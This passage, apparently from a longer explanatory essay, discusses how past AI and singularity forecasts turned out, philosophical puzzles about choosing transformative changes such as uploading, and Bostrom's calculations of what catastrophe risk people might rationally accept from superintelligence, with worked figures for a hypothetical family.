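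The surveys partly support his point about wording. Sarma and colleagues report that differences in phrasing can shift estimated dates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the technology stays the same. For the child, a shift that large could move the estimated arrival of human-level AI from their school years to the middle of their career.

People's impressions of how AI affects their work are poor evidence about work in 2045, because they can be very wrong even about work they have just finished. Sarma and colleagues report that in the METR experiment, AI tools made experienced software developers 19 per cent slower, but the developers believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

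### How past forecasts turned out

Researchers can't yet check most forecasts of a singularity, because the predicted dates haven't arrived. Weather forecasters can check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days when they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. Nobody has a comparable record for human-level AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. The forecasts that people can check have been wrong, some too early and others too late.

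Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023, when no machine surpassed people in every area, although his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed. When he ranked the possibilities in 1998, he put a very sudden takeoff from large numbers of small connected devices first. He put no singularity at all second, reasoning that programmers would never learn to manage such complex software. Developers have since made the fastest progress by training very large neural networks in data centres, an approach he didn't single out.

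Vinge did better with a test he proposed in his 1993 essay. He expected that if no singularity were coming, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s, leaving powerful machines in which nothing ever "woke up". Some measures, such as processor clock speed, did level off, but total computing power kept growing and AI advanced with it. This is evidence against the stagnation he described, but it doesn't show that a singularity will follow.

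Brain simulation has fallen further behind predictions. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said at a conference that researchers could build a model of the human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped found, began in 2013 with European Union backing and cost about €600 million. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing services, but no simulation of a whole human brain that worked like a real one. The project had changed its leadership and aims after hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014, so its results don't fully test whether Markram's goal was feasible.

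Forecasters have often made the opposite mistake about AI benchmarks and underestimated progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how AI would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 per cent, but the best system scored 50 per cent. Progress on resisting deliberately misleading images, however, was a little slower than they expected.

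The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar error in its 2022 forecasting tournament. Specialists gave AI an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it 2.3 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A good record of forecasting elections and wars evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about AI.

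A bolder forecast overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. "AI 2027", which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes step by step how AI might far surpass people by the end of 2027. In early 2026, some of them graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measured progress had run at very roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario places two years ahead would take about three. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on track, but they were grading their own work, and the early part of the scenario was also the least extraordinary.

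Forecasters have tended to expect whole technologies too early, yet they have underestimated several specific AI abilities that arrived within a few years. Always adding or subtracting ten years therefore wouldn't correct their errors. Drawing a rule from so few cases is also risky, because people remember the most embarrassing failures and the most surprising successes.

### Which kinds of prediction have lasted

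Forecasts of the general direction of change have usually been more accurate than forecasts of daily life. In 1900 the American writer John Elfreth Watkins published predictions for the next hundred years that Hanson regards as an example of accurate forecasting. Watkins correctly expected wireless telephones to span the world and people to send photographs over long distances. But he also thought that all city traffic would move underground, that the letters C, X and Q would drop out of the language, and that people would consider anyone who couldn't walk ten miles a weakling. He expected shops to deliver purchases to people's homes, but through pneumatic tubes.

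This may be because many inventions can push the world in the same direction, whereas a way of life depends on which invention succeeds, what it costs and what people like. Predicted dates are unreliable for a similar reason, since one unsolved problem can delay a project by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that expected dates for some versions of general AI on Metaculus have moved from about 50 years away to about five. Such a large revision is a reason to doubt the new dates too.

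Limits that come from physics have held up well, much better than those that come only from what people can imagine. No technology has sent a message faster than light, and Hanson's calculation about the distance between ems will be right if anybody ever builds one that runs at the speed he assumes. By contrast, a Boeing engineer reportedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than the 247, a 1930s airliner that carried ten passengers.

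Some conditional predictions have also been reliable. Sarma and colleagues describe AI "scaling laws" as remarkably consistent. These formulas predict how much a model's errors will fall if developers train it with a given amount of extra computing and data. They don't predict who will pay for the computing or which jobs the improved model will be able to do. Hanson's prediction about wages is also conditional. If copying skilled workers becomes cheap and legal, he expects their pay to fall towards the cost of running a copy. But no society has met that condition, so his claim is supported only by economic theory and looser historical comparisons.

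Conditional predictions are also easier to use than dates. In a paper drafted mostly by language models and checked by human researchers, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AI forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for serious attacks without first agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues also advise choosing in advance which observable events should change a plan, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research.

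The employee could do something similar without deciding between 2033 and 2047. They might plan to stop counting on 27 more years of salary, put off new borrowing and save more each month if AI starts finishing several-week projects at their firm without help. If that hasn't happened by the time they are 50, they will have lost very little by having the plan.

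## Whether a person can judge that such a future would be good for them

Even with a perfect forecast of daily life in 2050, the employee might be unable to tell whether they would like it. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that the usual way of making a choice fails for some experiences, because people can't know beforehand what the experience will be like or what they will care about afterwards.

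### Paul's vampires

People can judge a gamble by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A bet with an equal chance of winning $105 or losing $100 is worth $2.50 on average. This method works only if a person can put a value on every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two kinds of change that can prevent a person from doing so.

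An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit. People who have never tasted it may be told that it smells like dead rats and still not know whether they would enjoy it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's deepest preferences or goals. Paul thinks that having a first child usually does both. New parents discover a feeling they couldn't have imagined, and may stop caring about things that used to matter to them.

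In *The Transformative Experience*, Paul illustrates the problem with a one-time offer to become a vampire. You would become immortal, fast and strong, and would drink only the blood of humanely farmed animals. If you refuse, you will never find out what you missed. All your friends and relatives have already accepted, and they tell you it is fabulous. But you can't imagine what their new senses are like, and they now judge life by a vampire's preferences.

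Deciding whether to be uploaded raises the same problem as deciding whether to become a vampire. In Karnofsky's sketch, an employee gets a call from their friend Alice, who is on a virtual mountainside. The employee can't find out what her life is like without joining her, and might come to care about different things after doing so. They would also have to wonder whether their upload would be conscious at all.

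Most people would have even less choice about superintelligence, which could change their lives without anyone asking them. Carel and Kidd (2019), in *Expanding transformative experience*, point out that many transformations build up gradually, and that people undergo some of them because they are vulnerable or dependent on others. The employee would still need some view of whether the change was good to vote on it or advise the child.

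### What a person can know in advance

Some philosophers think Paul underestimates what people can know. Elizabeth Harman argues that somebody who has looked after a much younger sibling has some idea of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks people can imagine unfamiliar experiences by building up from familiar ones. The employee could imagine parts of an uploaded life this way, since they know what it is like to make a video call or to be free of pain. But nothing in their life resembles thinking a thousand times faster than their family. A world run by machines may be easier to imagine, because some people have retired early or lived comfortably under governments they couldn't influence.

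It may also be possible to know that an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. Looking inside seems perfectly reasonable. Paul replies that people want to make life's biggest choices authentically, which for her means judging the outcomes for themselves instead of relying on other people's judgments. Authenticity matters less when the alternative is terrible, so the parent, if dying in pain, could reasonably choose an unknown life without worrying much about it.

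Richard Pettigrew offers a way to keep the usual method. A person who doesn't know how they would value a new life can spread their confidence over several possibilities, as they would with any other unknown. They must then decide how much weight to give to the preferences of their present and future selves. Suppose the employee now rates ordinary life at 7 out of 10 and uploaded life at 3, but expects that as an upload they would rate ordinary life at 2 and uploaded life at 8. If w is the weight they give to their later self, then

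value of ordinary life = 7(1 − w) + 2w = 7 − 5w

value of uploaded life = 3(1 − w) + 8w = 3 + 5w

Uploading scores higher if w is above 0.4, but the arithmetic gives the employee no basis for choosing w. Paul objects that this method treats a future self like a stranger whose interests have to be balanced against one's own. The method also assumes that an upload's 8 means the same as a human's 8, which nobody knows how to check.

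Paul's own solution is for people to ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become, rather than how good it would feel. This curiosity seems a poor reason to upload if a child depends on you. Paul's solution also doesn't help when every option is transformative. If most of the employee's friends had uploaded, refusing would lead to an unfamiliar life too.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggests approaching such decisions in small, reversible steps, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Under this approach, a society could introduce AI into its schools or courts on a trial basis. The approach would also favour replacing neurons gradually over using a scan that destroys the brain.

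### Learning from people who have already changed

If a million people had uploaded and nearly all were glad, that might be weaker evidence for the employee than it seemed, because the first volunteers would probably be dying or unusually enthusiastic, and the employee might be neither. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses childbirth to show why such differences matter. Suppose half of all mothers describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who had no epidural do. A woman who plans to refuse an epidural can't conclude that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding it miraculous. With uploading, we might not know which differences between people mattered.

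The change could also make people approve of it. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Nicholas Agar discusses the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless copies who see no reason to change back. If a procedure made everybody glad to have had it, whether or not it was good for them, their gladness would be no evidence that it was good. An upload's maker might even adjust the upload to sound satisfied.

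Outsiders can also misjudge how much a person values their life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The people who would make decisions on their behalf underestimated how much the patients valued that time. The patients may have adapted to illness, but they also knew things about their lives that healthy people didn't.

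Reports from uploads would be more convincing if they described benefits the employee already cared about. "I can walk without pain and I still read to my daughter" is more useful than "you can't imagine how wonderful it is". It would also help if uploads could return to a biological body, and if some of those who did still recommended uploading.

### Agar's case against radical enhancement

Agar accepts moderate enhancements, such as a better memory within roughly the human range, but objects to radical ones that would take abilities far beyond anything people now have. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that much of what people value depends on their being human, so an experience can be valuable for a human but not for a much more capable being.

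Sport is one of his examples. Spectators admire a great marathon runner partly because they know what it is like to run and get tired. They would find it harder to care about a being that could cover the distance in a few minutes. Relationships could suffer in the same way. The employee enjoys the child's jokes now, but after a thousandfold increase in intelligence, the employee might find them about as interesting as the movements of an ant.

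A common reply is that growing up also cuts people off from things they valued. An eight-year-old may dread losing interest in toys, but few adults regret having lost it. In his 2008 essay "Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", Bostrom argued more broadly that some lives with much greater abilities would be very good for the people who came to live them. Enhancement might also add new pleasures without removing the old ones, just as adults who enjoy novels can still enjoy reading a picture book to a child.

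The comparison with growing up is reassuring partly because growing up takes many years and most people do it alongside others of the same age. Radical enhancement could take an afternoon and might affect only one member of a family. Agar therefore has a stronger case against suddenly enhancing one family member than against gradually enhancing a whole family together.

### Whether a very long life would become tedious

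The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that endless life would be bad even for someone who stayed healthy. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its example from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos is 342 years old, but an elixir has kept her at the age of 42. Everything bores her, and she finally refuses to take the elixir again.

According to Williams, people have reason to go on living because of what he calls categorical desires. These are desires that don't depend on already expecting to be alive, such as a wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thinks an immortal person whose character stayed the same would eventually have done everything that could matter to somebody with that character. If their character kept changing, they might never be bored, but they would end up with aims that mean nothing to them now.

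John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that only some pleasures wear out. Climbing a mountain to prove that you can is satisfying once, but people can enjoy music, good food, sex or prayer again and again if they leave enough time between. Changes of character are also less worrying when each stage grows out of the last. A parent has different aims at 75 than at 20, yet had good reason at 20 to want to reach old age. Everybody Elina loved kept dying, and she might not have grown so cold if her friends could also have taken the elixir.

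Williams's argument is about life without end, so it doesn't show that people should refuse another hundred years, or even a thousand. It would be a reason to refuse a longer life only if people couldn't end it when they had had enough. A biological person with a very long life could presumably choose to die, but an upload might need permission from whoever controlled the computer.

### What would be left to do

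People could get bored much sooner if machines did everything better than they did. In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what would give people a purpose in a "solved world", where technology had advanced about as far as it could and society was well governed.

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem, because people could learn to use their leisure well, as some retired people do. But much of what people do in their free time also has a practical purpose. The employee runs to stay fit, studies Spanish to speak it, and helps the child with homework so the child learns. Bostrom considers a future in which a drug could keep the employee fit, a change to the brain could teach them Spanish overnight, and a robot would be a better and more patient tutor. The employee could still do all three activities, but would no longer have their usual reasons for doing them.

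Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could feel intense pleasure and have rich experiences of art, nature or ideas. They could do things for their own sake, and could give themselves artificial purposes by accepting rules, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Other people and traditions could provide further purposes. If the parent wants the employee to visit, no robot can go instead. A promise or a religious duty may also require a particular person to act.

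Of these, the purposes that come from other people seem the most secure, since they don't require anyone to pretend that a task still needs doing. But not everyone has them equally, and someone without close relatives would depend more on games and private pleasures than the parent, whose family might visit.

In the world Bostrom imagines, the political problems have also been solved. Long before then, the employee might lose the purpose that came from work and still have to worry about the rent.

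### Why utopias sound unpleasant

Many readers find such worlds unattractive. In his 2021 blog post "Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly", Karnofsky argues that this is largely because they are hard to describe. Descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull, because stories depend on conflict and a utopia has little of it. They tend to sound homogeneous, because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, so everyone seems to live the same way. They also sound alien, because they involve large changes to familiar customs, especially in families and friendships, and people dislike such changes.

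A good future might sound bad when described. If someone had told a farmer in 1700 that most people would one day live far from their parents, work indoors and spend their evenings looking at glowing screens, the farmer might have thought it sounded dreadful. A fuller account would also have mentioned painkillers and the survival of nearly all children. But some people who dislike a description of utopia aren't mistaken, because they have noticed that they would lose something they value.

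### The risk at which the gamble breaks even

If a new life would last long enough, the employee may not need to know exactly how good it would be. Bostrom's 2026 paper compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone alive will eventually die without a great medical advance. He takes a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist.

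Let L be the number of years a person can expect to live without superintelligence, M the number they can expect if it goes well, and p the chance that it kills everyone at once. The gamble gives them (1 − p)M years on average, so it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − p)M > L

which is the same as

p < 1 − L/M

Bostrom sets L at 40 years, roughly the average for everyone alive today. For M, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If success brought only 20 extra years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

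The table applies the same method to our family, assuming each member would otherwise live to 85. Amodei hopes AI could advance medicine enough for people to live 150 years.

| If superintelligence goes well | Child, 77 years left | Employee, 45 years left | Parent, 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 more years | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Life to 150 | 46% | 59% | 87% |
| 20 extra years | 21% | 31% | 67% |
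| 1,400 more years, discounted by 3% a year | 29% | 41% | 76% |
| The same, with each extra year worth less than the last | 22% | 32% | 66% |

The fourth row assumes that people care less about years that are further away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for a twentieth as much as a year today, and 1,400 years count for about as much as 33 undiscounted years.

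The last row also assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them, although their life expectancy would stay the same. Bostrom uses a formula, based on health research, in which twice as much life is only about 1.67 times as valuable. He also considers that life might be twice as good after superintelligence, which would raise the employee's figure in the last row from 32 to 60 per cent. Paul's problem applies here too, because nobody can check in advance whether "twice as good" is right.

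The rows with discounting use Bostrom's assumption that each person's risk of death stays the same every year. In reality the employee is unlikely to die soon, so they would lose more in an early catastrophe than the formula implies. If the employee were certain to live exactly 45 more years, the 41 per cent in the fourth row would fall to about 24 per cent. The child's 29 per cent would fall to about 8 per cent.

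If Williams were right that life loses its value after about 300 years, the employee could replace 1,400 with 300 and get a break-even risk of 85 per cent without discounting. The break-even risk depends much more on how strongly people discount the future than on whether they would still enjoy life after 1,000 years.

### How long to wait

Waiting could make superintelligence safer, but people would die in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, r the rate at which safety research reduces it, m₀ a person's yearly risk of death now and m₁ their yearly risk after success. Without discounting, the best waiting time in Bostrom's model is

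t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. A person should wait as long as another year reduces the risk from AI by enough to make up for the chance of dying during that year.

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait for somebody with 40 years left at 9.4 years. The same formula gives very different answers for different members of the family.

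| | Best wait | Risk of catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 15 years | 10% |
| Employee | 10 years | 17% |
| Parent | 4 months | 48% |

On these assumptions, the parent would have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving the employee's ten-year wait. If the risk started at 20 per cent, the parent would do best not to wait at all.

A long wait does little good if safety research makes almost no progress, and it isn't needed if the research succeeds quickly. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a very capable system but before they release it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself. He therefore recommends "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards that point and pausing there, often for a few months or years.

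To follow that advice, developers would have to know when they had reached the point at which to pause, and be willing to pause there. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent or push research into secret or military projects. He also says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### People who do not exist yet

The 97 per cent figure gives no weight to future generations. Suppose the employee cares about humanity's survival as much as about F extra years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive if nobody builds superintelligence. The break-even risk becomes

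p < (M − L) ÷ (M + F)

With M at 1,400 years, it falls from 97 to 56 per cent if F is 1,000 and to 12 per cent if F is 10,000. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few per cent, and that selfish people should accept more.

Concern for future people also affects how long it is best to wait before developing superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter supposed that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, that sacrifice lengthens the best wait from about 9 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at the end of the wait from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

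Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that Bostrom's paper also leaves out much of what living people want. They may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he was working out the consequences of one moral view, which he wouldn't necessarily endorse all things considered. This is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means the calculation doesn't show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable.

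### Other objections to the calculation

The formula treats death as the worst outcome and gives it a value of zero. Several commenters pointed out that a few powerful people might use superintelligence to enslave or torture everyone else. If the value of such a future were as far below zero as the good future's is above it, each percentage point of its probability would count as much as two percentage points of the risk of death.

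An average also doesn't show who benefits. If a procedure gave 3 per cent of people another 1,400 years and killed the rest, average remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom discusses how the old, the sick and the poor might gain more from an early launch, but his basic model assumes that everybody gets the longer life. The employee would need some reason to expect to be among those who get it.

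Commenters also complained that the paper gives too little attention to other ways of living longer. If ordinary medicine could get the employee to 150, their break-even risk would fall from 41 to 21 per cent, with 1,400 years at stake and a 3 per cent discount rate. Brain preservation might also reduce what a person loses by waiting. The family put the parent's chance of revival at 5 per cent. If revival brought another 1,400 years, multiplying the two would give 70 expected years, seven times what the parent has left. This is a good reason to distrust such a simple calculation, which lets a tiny chance of an enormous lifespan outweigh almost anything else.

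Not all older people accept the gamble. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom writes that he is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

The parent might also reject it because of the child. Bostrom acknowledges that a person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a later launch than their own interests would suggest, though he adds that younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Suppose superintelligence would give the parent and the child 20 extra years each. If the parent considered only their own life, they would break even at a risk of 67 per cent. If they cared about the child's years as much as their own, they would break even at 31 per cent.
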